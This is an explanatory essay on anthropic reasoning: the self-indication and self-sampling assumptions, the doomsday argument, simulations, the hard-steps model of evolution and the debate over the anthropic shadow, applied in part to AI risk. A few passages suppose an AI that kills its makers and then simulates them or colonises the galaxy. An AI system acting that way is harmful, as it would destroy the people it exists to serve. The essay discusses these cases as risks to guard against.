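SIA is disputed. Olum defends it with a thought experiment in which a large pool of people sit in separate waiting rooms. The experimenter tosses a fair coin and moves ten people into numbered rooms on heads, or a thousand on tails. If she picks them at random and you are picked, you should think tails 99 percent likely. If you then find that you are in one of the first ten rooms, the probability of tails returns to 50 percent. But if she had promised to include you however the coin landed, you would learn nothing from being picked, and finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms would make heads 99 percent likely.

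Olum thinks existing is like being picked at random. To reach the doomsday conclusion, you would have to believe that you in particular were guaranteed to exist, and at most ten of the thousand people could have had that guarantee.

Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, reject this defense, though they think the doomsday argument is inconclusive. *Is Many Likelier than Few* finds no compelling evidence for SIA beyond its usefulness in cancelling the doomsday argument.

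Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now*, argues that SIA doesn't change how many observers we should expect locally, because the extra observers it favors could live anywhere in the universe. His version of the doomsday argument gives the same risk of global catastrophe under SSA and SIA, about 0.2 percent a year, or 18 percent over a century. Whether or not he is right, none of the arguments so far makes a long future more likely than ordinary evidence does.

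### People who only seem to live now

To get better than even odds, the optimist needs the larger world to contain more people in our position, that is, people who have evidence that they live early in history. Simulations could contain such people. In a comment under his post with Miller, Turchin suggested that if he survives into a world whose AI is interested in humans, there will be many later copies of him who think they are in the past.

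Suppose 99 billion of the trillion people in the larger world are simulated ancestors who believe they are among the first billion. The larger world then has 100 billion people in our position, and the smaller world still has 1 billion.

| Rule | Before you know your place | After you seem to be in the first billion | The same, with 99 billion simulated ancestors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1,000 to 1 for the larger world | Even | 100 to 1 for the larger world |
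| SSA | Even | 1,000 to 1 for the smaller world | 10 to 1 for the smaller world |

Under SSA, simulated ancestors can weaken the doomsday argument but not reverse it. Even if everyone in the larger world were in our position, the odds would only return to even. Karlin therefore needs both SIA, or something like it, and a great many simulations. The memories he mentions don't help, because someone who remembers the 2020s from a later century knows they are not living in the 2020s.

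Simulations could also fill a gap in the idea of a future anthropic shadow. In the earlier example of a war over Taiwan, 71 percent of survivors have a war in their past, but people living before the catastrophe should expect one only 20 percent of the time. Now suppose that survivors faithfully simulate every moment of that earlier period a certain number of times. Under SIA, the results for someone who seems to be living in it are:

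| Simulated copies of each moment | Chance that you will see a war | Chance that you are not simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% |
| 1 | 26% | 88% |
| 10 | 50% | 42% |
| 100 | 68% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 0.7% |

With enough simulations, you should expect a war. But the last column shows that people who aren't simulated still have a 20 percent chance of war and a 14 percent chance of surviving the catastrophe. All of the extra optimism comes from the chance that you are in a simulation of a danger that somebody else has already escaped. In that case, your future depends on how long they keep the simulation running.

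This makes the argument a poor reason to stop working on AI safety, since only people who aren't simulated can affect whether humanity survives. *Prediction Markets Have an Anthropic Bias to Deal With* recommends continuing the work in case Karlin is wrong. It also argues that even if he is right, a world in which ordinary research aligns AI is much better than one in which a nuclear war prevents AI.

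The argument also depends on several guesses about the simulations. Karlin acknowledges that nobody knows whether simulated people would have experiences, and if they don't, they add no moments to the total. He also assumes that simulations of whole societies aren't vastly outnumbered by simulations built around one person. If survivors mostly replayed their own lives, you should expect to be someone who personally survives. But Karlin thinks most people alive today could die without much effect on the count, because survivors would simulate the dead too.

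A more serious problem is that humans might not be the ones running the simulations. The reply to Karlin argues that SIA favors a reality full of experience of any kind, which could belong to aliens or conscious AIs. An AI that had killed everyone might simulate the people who built it. If such AIs ran as many simulations of our period as human survivors did, the chance of war in the table would go back to 20 percent in every row.

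The method can also make you arbitrarily confident. With 1,000 copies of each moment, you should be 99.4 percent sure that your moment belongs to the history of a world that survived, and with a million copies you should be even surer. Bostrom makes the same kind of objection to SIA, using a "presumptuous philosopher" who tells physicists not to bother testing two theories of the universe because one predicts a trillion times more observers. Olum mostly accepts the philosopher's conclusion, but suggests that we might give a theory a lower starting probability in proportion to the size of the universe it describes. Applying the same penalty to futures full of simulations would cancel the optimist's gain.

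In a later paper, *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, Olum asks why we don't already find ourselves in a huge civilization. One that had filled its galaxy might have 10^19 members, a billion times as many as ours. If even a tenth of civilizations were that large, only about one observer in a hundred million would live outside them. He considers whether we might belong to a huge civilization without knowing it, but sees no reason why large civilizations would keep a significant share of their members unaware.

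This counts heavily against simulated ancestors under SSA, where their share of the population matters, whereas under SIA only their number matters. A civilization of 10^19 people could include simulations of everyone on Earth today if about one in a billion of its people were simulated ancestors.

### Whether the future can affect the present

It can seem absurd that we could predict what will happen next year from the number of people who live later. Bostrom explores this with a story about Adam and Eve, the only people in the world, who know that having a child would lead to billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so the couple firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. The ordinary chance of such a deer appearing is 1 in 10,000. Under SSA, Adam should be almost certain that it will come, since otherwise he would be one of the first two people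 out of billions.

Bostrom replies that the couple's resolution would indicate that a deer was coming but would not cause it to come, just as a falling barometer indicates rain without causing it. If the couple tried this, a deer would almost certainly not appear. Adam would have reasoned correctly from an extremely unusual position and still reached a false conclusion.

Olum finds it simpler to reject the reasoning. Suppose a gambler is about to throw fair dice and will spend any winnings on space colonies. It would be strange if the possibility of people later living in those colonies lowered her chance of winning. Under SIA it doesn't, because SIA raises the probability of a larger future by as much as her being born before it lowers that probability.

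In both stories, an event becomes less likely if it would lead to a large future, which is the opposite of what Karlin needs. Suppose there are no simulations, only one of the possible worlds is real, and a world that survives ends up with 1,000 times as many people as one that doesn't. Under SSA, the chance of war in the earlier example then falls from 20 percent to about 12 percent, because war improves humanity's chance of a long future.

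A commenter on Karlin's essay called the whole idea "literal magic". The commenter wrote that nobody would take seriously a claim that psychic powers from God protect civilization from extinction, but that people accept the same claim when it is called "Anthropic Shadow and Strong Self-Sampling Assumption".

Turchin replied that we can already observe one anthropic miracle, the survival of life on Earth for about 4 billion years despite asteroids, supervolcanoes and a changing Sun. He cited the geologist A. Shcherbakov, who wrote that the atmosphere stayed between about 10 and 40 °C. According to Shcherbakov, the planet came close to freezing over four times and to a runaway greenhouse four times, but last-minute events such as volcanic eruptions prevented both. The commenter answered that observation selection effects explain this no better than divine intervention does.

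That answer goes too far. If there are enough planets, some will keep a steady climate by chance, and observers will find themselves on those planets. But Turchin's example doesn't support a forecast of war, because selection has not yet removed anyone who will see peace.

The charge of magic would not apply to simulated ancestors, because events would happen in the usual order. The war would come first, some people would survive it, and their descendants would later simulate people who had not yet experienced it.

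## Where observers may find hard problems already solved: the evolution of intelligence

Turchin's example of Earth's steady climate raises the older question of how much luck it took for intelligent life to exist. We can learn very little about this from the fact that it exists here. As Brandon Carter, one of the originators of the doomsday argument, explained in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), the first planet we could examine was our own, so we were certain to find life on it whether life is common or extremely rare. Carter looked for evidence in the timing of evolution instead.

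### Why intelligence appeared late

The Sun will burn hydrogen for a total of about 10 billion years, and humans appeared when Earth was nearly 5 billion years old. Carter thought it strange that these figures are so close. A star's lifetime depends on nuclear physics and the pace of evolution depends on biology, so the two could easily have differed by a factor of thousands or millions.

If intelligence usually evolves in far less time than a star lasts, it should have appeared while Earth was young. If it usually takes about as long as a star lasts, the match is an unexplained coincidence. Carter preferred the third possibility, that it usually takes far longer. In that case, most planets never produce intelligence. On the few that do, it has to appear before the star fails, probably fairly late.

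In the hard-steps model, a hard step is a transition that intelligent life requires but that will probably not happen in the time available. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) compares this to throwing two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

### How long a hard step takes

The economist Robin Hanson found a simple way to show what successful planets would have in common. In *The Great Filter* (1998), you have one hour to open five locks in order, by trial and error. The first lock has one dial with ten numbers, the second has two dials, and so on, so each lock usually takes ten times as long as the one before. Only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. Hanson gives the average times for those rare attempts:

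| Lock | Usual average time | Average when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 hours | 0.0096 hours |
| 2 dials | 0.1 hours | 0.075 hours |
| 3 dials | 1 hour | 0.20 hours |
| 4 dials | 10 hours | 0.24 hours |
| 5 dials | 100 hours | 0.24 hours |
| Time left over | – | 0.24 hours |

The easy locks take about as long as usual. The fifth lock is ten times as hard as the fourth, but in successful attempts it takes no longer, because those attempts exclude anyone who needed even two hours for it.

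Suppose a planet stays habitable for a time T, and a single step has an expected time of 1,000T. The step has the same tiny chance of happening in any million years, and on most planets it never happens. Where it does happen, it is about as likely to have come early in the habitable period as late, so on average it took T/2. If the expected time were a million times T, the step would happen on far fewer planets, but on those it would still take T/2 on average.

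Now suppose there are n hard steps. The chance that they happen at one particular set of moments, in the right order, is about the same as for any other set. On successful planets, the moments are therefore like n points dropped at random on a line of length T, which cut the line into n + 1 pieces. If you join the ends of the line to make a circle, the join is just one more random point, and nothing distinguishes one piece from another. They must all have the same average length:

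average time for each hard step ≈ T/(n + 1)

The last piece is the time remaining after the final step, so it has the same average length as the others. Difficulty affects only how many planets succeed. If the steps have expected times τ₁, τ₂, …, τₙ, then:

P(all n steps finish within T) ≈ (1/n!) × (T/τ₁) × (T/τ₂) × … × (T/τₙ)

Here n! is the number of orders in which the steps could fall, only one of which is right.

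For example, suppose two steps have expected times of 10T and 1,000T. The chance that both finish in time is about 1/2 × 1/10 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 20,000. Out of a million such planets, about 95,000 would complete the first step and about 50 would complete both. On those 50, each step took about T/3 on average, and about T/3 remains. A geologist on one of them couldn't tell from the dates that one step was a hundred times harder than the other. If the second step were a thousand times harder, only 1 planet in 20 million would succeed, and on the successful planets each step would still have taken about T/3 on average.

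All of this assumes that a step has a constant chance of happening at any time. Some processes instead take a fixed time, like a burning fuse. *great filter hard step math explained intuitively* subtracts the total length of these "fuse steps" from T, then divides the remainder among the hard steps and the time left over after the last one.

### Reading Earth's history

The time left over should be about as long as one hard step, so it gives a rough estimate of how many there were. In 1983 Carter thought about half of Earth's habitable period had passed, which suggests one or two. Later climate models indicated that the brightening Sun will make Earth too hot for complex life in about a billion years. On those figures, five-sixths of the habitable period has passed, and Carter raised the estimate to five or six. Watson (2008) made a best guess of four, while Hanson suggested seven to nine.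 These estimates are loose because the model predicts wide variation. In Hanson's calculation, the standard deviation of a hard step's duration is at least 76 percent of its average.

The model also weakens the common argument that life must start easily because it appeared within a few hundred million years of Earth becoming habitable. Hanson argues in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998) that if several hard steps had to come later, observers will tend to live on planets where life began early, however improbable that was.

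Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, fixed the number of steps and estimated how hard each was. Their main version has four steps: the origin of life, cells with nuclei (eukaryotes), sexual reproduction, and human intelligence. They dated the first three to 3.8, 1.8 and 1.2 billion years ago, and assumed that Earth is habitable for a total of 5.2 billion years.

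They first assumed that each step's expected time was equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude, from minutes to far longer than the age of the universe. They then compared how well different expected times predict the dates. Because we could see these dates only if every step finished in time, they divided the probability of the dates by the probability that every step would finish in time.

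| Chance that a planet like Earth completes all four steps | Probability before using the dates | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| More than 1 in 10^12 | 39% | 1.4% |
| More than 1 in 10^24 | 71% | 11% |

The observable universe has around 10^24 stars, so on these figures we are probably alone in it.

The dates are good evidence that the steps were not all quick, but much weaker evidence of how slow they were. Any expected times much longer than the window fit the dates about equally well. The extremely small chances in the table therefore depend heavily on the range of times that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed at the start. When they tested narrower ranges, they found that putting half the probability on a better than 1 in 10 chance of intelligence would require ruling out in advance any step with an expected time above about 4 billion years.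 They reasonably considered that too restrictive, since nobody knows how life or complex cells began.

The result also depends on whether you use SIA, which favors worlds with more observers. SIA multiplies the probability of each set of expected times by the chance that a planet finishes. This exactly cancels the division by that chance, so extremely slow steps become very unlikely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that SIA would undermine their conclusion, but think it has consequences too strange to accept. You should think that intelligence evolved fairly easily if you use SIA, and have more reason to think we were lucky if you don't. Whether to use SIA was also the choice that separated the 93 percent and 10 percent answers about the danger from AI.

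Because we don't orbit a red dwarf star, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also predict that something makes planets around red dwarfs much less suitable for life than Earth, which astronomers could check. Red dwarfs last about a trillion years, which gives hard steps far more time. If their planets were as suitable for life as Earth, each would be between 10,000 and 10 billion times as likely to produce intelligence, depending on the number of steps.

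### Whether the steps were hard

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. They examine five popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals, and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable.

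But an easy step can also happen only once. The first organisms to make oxygen may have outcompeted any later ones before those could get started. Their oxygen also destroyed the chemical conditions in which life first arose, which may have prevented life from arising a second time.

In other cases, several origins may have left no trace. The ancestors of plants and algae gained photosynthesis more than a billion years ago by taking in a bacterium, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing within the past 140 million years. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived a billion years ago and died out, we would probably never have learned of them.

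Mills and colleagues attribute the late arrival of humans to the slow rise of oxygen. Humans need at least half of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere reliably reached that level only about 400 million years ago. Earth was therefore uninhabitable for humans for the first 91 percent of its history. If they are right, intelligence might appear on most planets like ours after a long wait, whereas Carter had assumed that nothing would have delayed it.

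Carter had answered the point about oxygen by 2007, arguing that because living things produced it, its rise might itself have been a hard step or the result of one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tried a version of their model in which two transitions had to wait for oxygen. This made fast steps more plausible, but they still found a probability of over 60 percent that the chance of intelligence evolving was below 1 in 10^12. Mills and colleagues accept that if the rise of oxygen was improbable, there would still be hard steps, though geological ones. They say they have offered an alternative to the hard-steps model without disproving it.

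The gaps between the five candidate steps average 0.84 billion years and differ by a factor of only two or three, which fits the model well. This isn't conclusive, because Hanson and Watson had proposed even spacing as a test for choosing candidates, so some of the regularity may come from how the steps were chosen. Other planets could provide better evidence. If telescopes find plenty of oxygen on older Earth-like planets, the early steps can't have been very hard.

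We can't yet tell whether intelligence evolved through several very lucky events or through a slow process that was always likely to succeed. Miller and Turchin's two explanations for surviving AI, luck and a small danger, pose the same difficulty. In both cases, observers can be certain to find that things went well without being able to tell why.

### Enough planets to get lucky

Carter's explanation needs many planets. If the universe had only one, and its chance of evolving intelligence were 1 in 20,000, there would probably be no observers anywhere. With 20,000 planets, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent, and with 100,000 it is more than 99 percent. On the many-worlds interpretation, different branches could provide the extra attempts even if there were only one planet.

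Extra planets, like extra branches, help only with what depends on chance. Chance affects whether the right molecules meet in time, but not how hard it is for chemicals to form a living cell. If a step is impossible, it will not happen even on a trillion planets.

### The step after observers appear

Suppose a planet has completed the two steps of 10T and 1,000T, and its inhabitants now face a third, which also has an expected time of 1,000T. They have about T/3 left on average, so their chance of completing it is about 1 in 3,000. If 3,000 such civilizations each concluded that they would probably complete the third step because observers always find the hard steps behind them, about 2,999 would be wrong.

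The inhabitants of the successful one would later look back on three completed steps, each taking about T/4 on average. They would be right that anyone in their position must have completed all three. But this didn't help them before the third step, when they couldn't distinguish themselves from the 2,999 that failed.

Selection explains the earlier successes because a planet that fails before intelligence evolves has no observers. That past luck doesn't make alignment any easier. Alignment is still unsolved, and we exist now whether or not anyone will solve it, so the observers in our position include people who will fail.

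The hard-steps model can support a more limited optimism when combined with the fact that we see no sign of any civilization having spread across our galaxy or a neighboring one. Hanson concludes that one or more steps between lifeless matter and such an expansion must be extremely improbable, and he calls these steps the Great Filter. We could already be past almost all of the filter if evolution was hard enough, but if it was easy, something probably stops civilizations at our stage or later. Hanson therefore thinks it would be bad news to learn that intelligence evolves easily.

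Our future could still be dangerous even if the steps behind us were very hard. One combination that Hanson thinks could explain why we see no alien civilizations has about nine hard steps, each with an expected time of around 30 billion years, but it also gives humanity only about a 1 percent chance of avoiding self-destruction or a permanent ban on colonization. *Hope For A Lumpy Filter* shows how much our chances depend on how evenly the difficulty is spread. It imagines ten possible obstacles in our past and five in our future, with a total difficulty equal to winning 60 coin tosses in a row. If the difficulty is spread evenly, we still have to win 20 tosses, a chance of about one in a million. If it all lies in one obstacle chosen at random, there is a two-thirds chance that we have already passed it.

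The silence is also a poor guide to the danger from AI in particular. Hanson counts intelligent machines among the likely colonists of space, so an AI that killed its makers and then spread across the galaxy would be as visible as any other civilization.

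## Whether a record of survival hides danger or shows safety

Observers can exist only where the hard steps happened and certain disasters did not. Nobody will ever find the crater of an asteroid that wiped out all life on their planet, however often such asteroids strike. If this selection effect, called the anthropic shadow, makes the past look safer than it was, anyone who estimates future risks from the historical record will underestimate them.

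### Catastrophes that nobody could record

The modern argument began when physicists asked whether high-energy collisions in particle accelerators could turn Earth into a black hole or trigger vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Piet Hut and Martin Rees offered reassurance in 1983 by pointing out that Earth and the Moon have survived about 4.5 billion years of cosmic-ray collisions with far more energy than any accelerator produces.

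Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) replied in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that such reasoning gives "a false sense of security". Even if vacuum decay typically sterilized a region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would find themselves in a region it had missed.

Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using Earth's formation date, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier, because a region of space must survive longer for observers to appear on a late-forming planet. They calculated that if decay occurred more than once every 2.5 billion years on average, fewer than 5 percent of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as Earth. At a stricter confidence level, they concluded that it occurs at most about once every billion years.

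*Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* argues that the method works only for a catastrophe that can also stop planets from forming. A microscopic black hole can't swallow a planet that doesn't exist yet, so a planet that forms late is as likely as one that forms early to survive its first few billion years. The objection is right, but it does not apply to vacuum decay, which would also stop planets from forming. For the other dangers, Tegmark and Bostrom could point to the survival of objects whose destruction we would have lived to notice, such as the other planets in the solar system and stars more than 10 billion years old.

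Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave the idea its name and a formula. Suppose a catastrophe had a chance P of happening in some past period, and that humanity would survive it with a chance Q. Survivors live either in a world where it didn't happen, which has probability 1 − P, or in one where it happened and spared them, which has probability PQ. The chance that survivors will find the catastrophe in their past is therefore:

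PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues use the example of a supervolcano like Toba in Sumatra, which may have cut the human population to about 1,000 when it erupted 74,000 years ago. If the chance of such an eruption in a million years is 0.5 and the chance of surviving it is 0.1, then out of 100 worlds, 50 have no eruption, 5 survive one, and 45 die. Only 5 of the 55 surviving worlds, or about 9 percent, have an eruption in their past. They conclude that the real probability is 5.5 times the survivors' estimate.

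The same formula gives a larger factor for catastrophes that are rarer or deadlier:

| Chance of the catastrophe (P) | Factor if half survive (Q = 0.5) | If 1 in 10 survive (Q = 0.1) | If 1 in 100 survive (Q = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 9.1 | 90.1 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 9.9 | 99.0 |

As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for events certain to kill everyone, we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates". Vacuum decay is such an event, so they reject Hut and Rees's argument.

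Ćirković and colleagues apply the anthropic shadow only to hazards that could have killed our ancestors and whose frequency we estimate mainly from traces on Earth, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Evidence from beyond Earth weakens the effect. For example, astronomers can see supernovae in other galaxies, and our existence didn't depend on whether those stars exploded. Ćirković and colleagues see a possible trace of the shadow in the crater record, which has no craters that are both very large and very recent. But if giant impacts are rare, we wouldn't expect one in the last million years anyway.

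*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) had already used the anthropic shadow against an argument that planets like ours are rare. That argument starts from the observation that Earth seems to have had catastrophes of just the right number and size for intelligence to evolve. Ćirković replied that selection would erase or distort any record we could use to check this.

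A character in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* makes the same kind of argument about AI. She expects everyone to die soon after somebody publishes a way to build AI that competently pursues a goal of its own. If so, nobody can look back on such a publication, and the lack of one is "not much evidence for its difficulty". She thinks today's language models may be about as impressive as AI can get without killing everyone. She also says we wouldn't know if everyone had died in many timelines during each AI "winter", a period when progress and funding stalled.

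### Two effects that cancel

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the formula but denies that it makes the historical record misleading. The formula starts from the true chance of an eruption and gives the number of eruptions that survivors should expect to find. Geologists have to infer that chance from the number they find. They should also consider that life is more likely to have lasted this long if eruptions are rare.

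Suppose the record covers 11 periods of a million years each and contains one eruption. As before, any eruption has a 90 percent chance of ending life. The geologist wants to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 or 1/11.

| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | What it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | The lower chance, by 281 to 1 |
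| One eruption, given that life survived | 39% | 9.9% | The higher chance, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | The lower chance, by 72 to 1 |

Ćirković and colleagues' argument depends on the middle row. If the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2, survivors will typically find one eruption in 11 periods, so finding one fits that chance well. But a planet with so many eruptions would almost never have lasted for 11 periods, and this outweighs the good fit. The final odds of 72 to 1 are the same as you would get from tossing a coin 11 times, seeing one head, and comparing a 1/11 chance of heads with a 1/2 chance.

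The answers match because the chance that life survives one eruption is 1/10 whether eruptions are common or rare. So once you have counted the eruptions, you learn nothing more about their rate from the fact that life survived. Thomas calls the mistake a form of base-rate neglect, which means judging by new evidence and forgetting how likely each possibility was beforehand.

For an eruption that would certainly kill everyone, the count has to be zero. Thomas compares this to a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row, which should make you confident that its chance of landing heads is close to zero. An estimate of exactly zero is probably slightly too low, but that's true for any event that hasn't happened yet.

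### From a coin to a volcano

One objection is that a volcano, unlike a coin, can kill the person doing the counting. Thomas answers it by changing one detail at a time.

Jacob tosses a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. His dog, Gemma, has a known chance of barking each time she sees heads, but this time she never barks. Jacob counted the heads, so he can estimate the coin's bias from his count and ignore Gemma's silence. If he hadn't counted, her silence would suggest that there were few heads.

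Jill lives on Mars and studies eruptions on Earth. Eruptions now replace heads, and fatal eruptions replace barks. Jill is in no danger, but a fatal eruption, unlike a bark, would reduce the number of people who ever live. Thomas thinks this makes no difference. If you know the chance of an event, your confidence that it will happen should match that chance, and you shouldn't have to work out how it would affect the population first.

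This is the most disputable step. Under SSA, a person who learns who they are after starting out not knowing should shift towards worlds with fewer people, as in the doomsday argument. Their confidence can match the known chance before or after they learn this, but not always both. Thomas would keep the match afterward, when people are in a normal situation, and not worry about what someone with no idea who they are should think.

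The last person is Jack, who lives on Earth at the same time as Jill. Jill could have discovered a fatal eruption in Earth's past, and Jack could not. But they can share what they know until both know the history of Earth, how eruptions work, and that Jack and Jill exist. Jack's only extra knowledge is then that he is Jack, which is no evidence about volcanoes. If Jill should conclude that eruptions are about as common as the record suggests, so should Jack.

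The familiar examples of selection seem to support the opposite conclusion, but as Thomas points out, the lesson of the fishing example depends on why the net has large holes. If someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. Similarly, a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from their long lives, because some people will reach 100 on almost any diet. But if the researcher picks ten young people on the diet and all of them reach 100, the diet looks very healthy.

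Earth can seem more like the centenarians, since we could only have found ourselves on a planet where life had lasted. The blogger Scott Alexander raised a version of this worry in the comments on Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post that shared Thomas's paper. If 99.9 percent of planets can't support life, we will still find ourselves on one that can, so judging by our own planet would make us far too optimistic about planets in general. The worry is that it might also make us too optimistic about catastrophes.

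A commenter named Trammell replied that a record of survival does hide danger if the question is about other planets. Our survival doesn't show that a planet picked at random is safe. It does suggest that Earth is safe, with a suitable atmosphere and few supervolcanoes. Similarly, a centenarian's long life is a poor guide to the health of the population, but a good sign that this person had a strong heart.

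Thomas applies the same correction to two earlier estimates. Tegmark and Bostrom treated the existence of observers as given and used only Earth's late formation. If we also count the 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay as evidence, the same 95 percent standard gives an average wait of at least 4.5 billion years instead of 2.5 billion.

The other estimate comes from a 2019 paper by Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall on the natural risk of human extinction. Humans have lasted for about 200,000 years, which favors an annual risk of 1 in 100 million over one of 7 in 100,000 by about a million to one. They worried that if a species needs 200,000 years to learn to study its own past, any species that does so will have survived that long, whatever its risk. In that extreme case, their correction makes the record useless as evidence. Thomas replies that a species facing the higher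 risk would hardly ever survive that long, and that accounting for this restores the original million to one.

### The firing squad and the two guns

John Leslie's story of a firing squad tests the intuition behind the shadow. Fifty expert marksmen fire at you, and all of them miss. Leslie thought you should suspect they meant to miss. He found it plainly inadequate to say that your survival needs no explanation because you wouldn't be around to wonder about it if they had hit you.

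Suppose you had thought there was only a one in a million chance of a secret order to miss, and that an expert misses by accident one time in ten. The probability that all fifty miss by accident is 1 in 10^50. After they all miss, the odds in favor of a secret order are about 10^44 to 1. The fact that you could never have observed a hit doesn't make fifty accidental misses any more likely.

The story best fits catastrophes that someone could have made predictions about beforehand, as the prisoner could about the shots. People were alive before the Cold War, and are alive now before any AI catastrophe, but nobody was alive three billion years ago to predict whether an asteroid would sterilize Earth. For ancient catastrophes, you need Thomas's comparison with Mars or an explicit rule such as SSA or SIA.

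Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, found the same cancellation as Thomas. He imagined a catastrophe that sometimes turns the sky from blue to green. People under a blue sky will tend to find fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate implies, but they can still trust their count. Crisford then asked what changes if the catastrophe kills people instead. One possible answer is that you should treat your own existence as certain, so you can never learn anything from having survived.

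Crisford shows what is wrong with this using a game of Russian roulette with two guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000, the other once in 1,000. You pick a gun at random, pull the trigger and survive. By Bayes' rule, you are 99.9 percent likely to be holding the safer gun, so you would do better to keep it if you had to play again. Someone who thinks they learned nothing from surviving should be willing to accept a dollar to switch.

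Before the game begins, an outside observer can calculate that a player who keeps the same gun will survive both rounds about half the time. A player who switches will survive about one time in 1,000, because switching means facing the dangerous gun once.

The commenter Jonas Moss had argued that survivors must reason only from possibilities in which they exist, and thought it obvious that they learn nothing from the first pull. After considering the two strategies, he decided it was incoherent to treat survival as certain when learning about the guns but not when choosing one, and he withdrew his argument. Christopher King has similarly criticized the shadow as a failure to follow a consistent policy.

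This also counts against the argument about AI in the dialogue. If people have been trying to build an AI that would kill everyone as soon as they succeeded, each year of survival is some evidence that such an AI is hard to build. The evidence may be weak, but the fact that nobody could have observed the alternative doesn't make it worthless.

### One Cold War or many

Suppose the Cold War had either a 99 percent or a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction, and you initially consider these equally likely. On a strong version of the anthropic shadow, the fact that you are living after the Cold War is no evidence about which is true. Neither SSA nor SIA supports this conclusion if there is only one inhabited planet.

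Suppose a billion people live before the Cold War, and another billion live after it if humanity survives. Unlike SSA, SIA starts by favoring the lower risk, because worlds where humanity survives have twice as many people.

| Rule | Chance that the risk was high, before you know when you live | After you learn that you live after the Cold War |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50% | 1.1% |
| SIA | 35% | 1.1% |

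Learning that you live after the Cold War rules out every world that ended. This leaves 1 percent of the high-risk worlds and 90 percent of the low-risk ones, so the odds are 90 to 1 in favor of low risk. All the remaining worlds have two billion people, so the two rules give the same odds.

Crisford could make the anthropic shadow work only by assuming that there are many inhabited planets and that your reference class contains only people at the same point in history as you. Suppose many planets each go through a Cold War, and the risk is either 99 percent on all of them or 10 percent on all of them; in both cases, somebody will survive somewhere.

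| Planets | Rule and reference class | Odds in favor of low risk, for someone living afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Many, all with the same risk | SIA | 90 to 1 |
| Many, all with the same risk | SSA, everyone who ever lives | 48 to 1 |
| Many, all with the same risk | SSA, only people living afterward | Even |
| Many, half with each risk | SIA, or SSA with either class | 90 to 1 |

Under SSA, if your reference class includes everyone, you compare the share of people who live afterward. That share is 1 in 101 if the risk is high and 90 in 190 if it is low, so you still learn a lot from surviving. If your reference class includes only people who live afterward, the share is 100 percent in both cases and you learn nothing.

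Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Rose's post, found that adding just one other planet can make SIA and SSA give different answers. In his example, the risk is either 50 percent or 10 percent, and the two are equally likely at first. Survival lowers the probability of the higher risk to 35.7 percent under SIA, but only to 38.5 percent under SSA. Trammell attributed the difference to the doomsday argument, which keeps some of its force because the other planet's fate is uncertain.

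The last row of the table matters most for the dispute. If some planets are dangerous and others are safe, most survivors live on the safe ones, and the shadow disappears whichever reference class you choose. The shadow can remain only if the danger is fixed and the same everywhere. Vacuum decay would meet this condition and the difficulty of alignment might, but the supply of asteroids would not, because it varies between planets. AI is therefore one of the few cases where someone who believes in the shadow can still defend it by appealing to the choice of reference class.

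Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, argues for a narrow reference class that includes only people able to understand the anthropic shadow. Such people have existed in significant numbers for about 50 years. He thinks you should regard yourself as randomly chosen from the people thinking about the same question, however intelligent everyone else may be.

Crisford finds such a specific choice hard to justify. It isn't clear what "the same point in history" would mean for aliens. It could be 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, or 100,000 years after they began to use language. Bostrom also gives little weight to anthropic conclusions that hold only for a particular reference class, and rejects the doomsday argument partly for this reason.

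Oddly, someone who uses a class that moves along with the present could also live through twenty more Cold Wars without ever becoming more confident that they are fairly safe, while Jill, watching from Mars, would have become confident long before then.

The anthropic shadow also hides only disasters that leave no survivors. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors who would rebuild. If such wars were common, most people would live after one and know about it, so selection can't easily explain why we have no nuclear war in our past. Turchin answers that a war would destroy the major universities, leaving few people to discuss anthropics. This answer again depends on excluding nearly everyone else from the reference class.

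### If dangerous planets were more common to begin with

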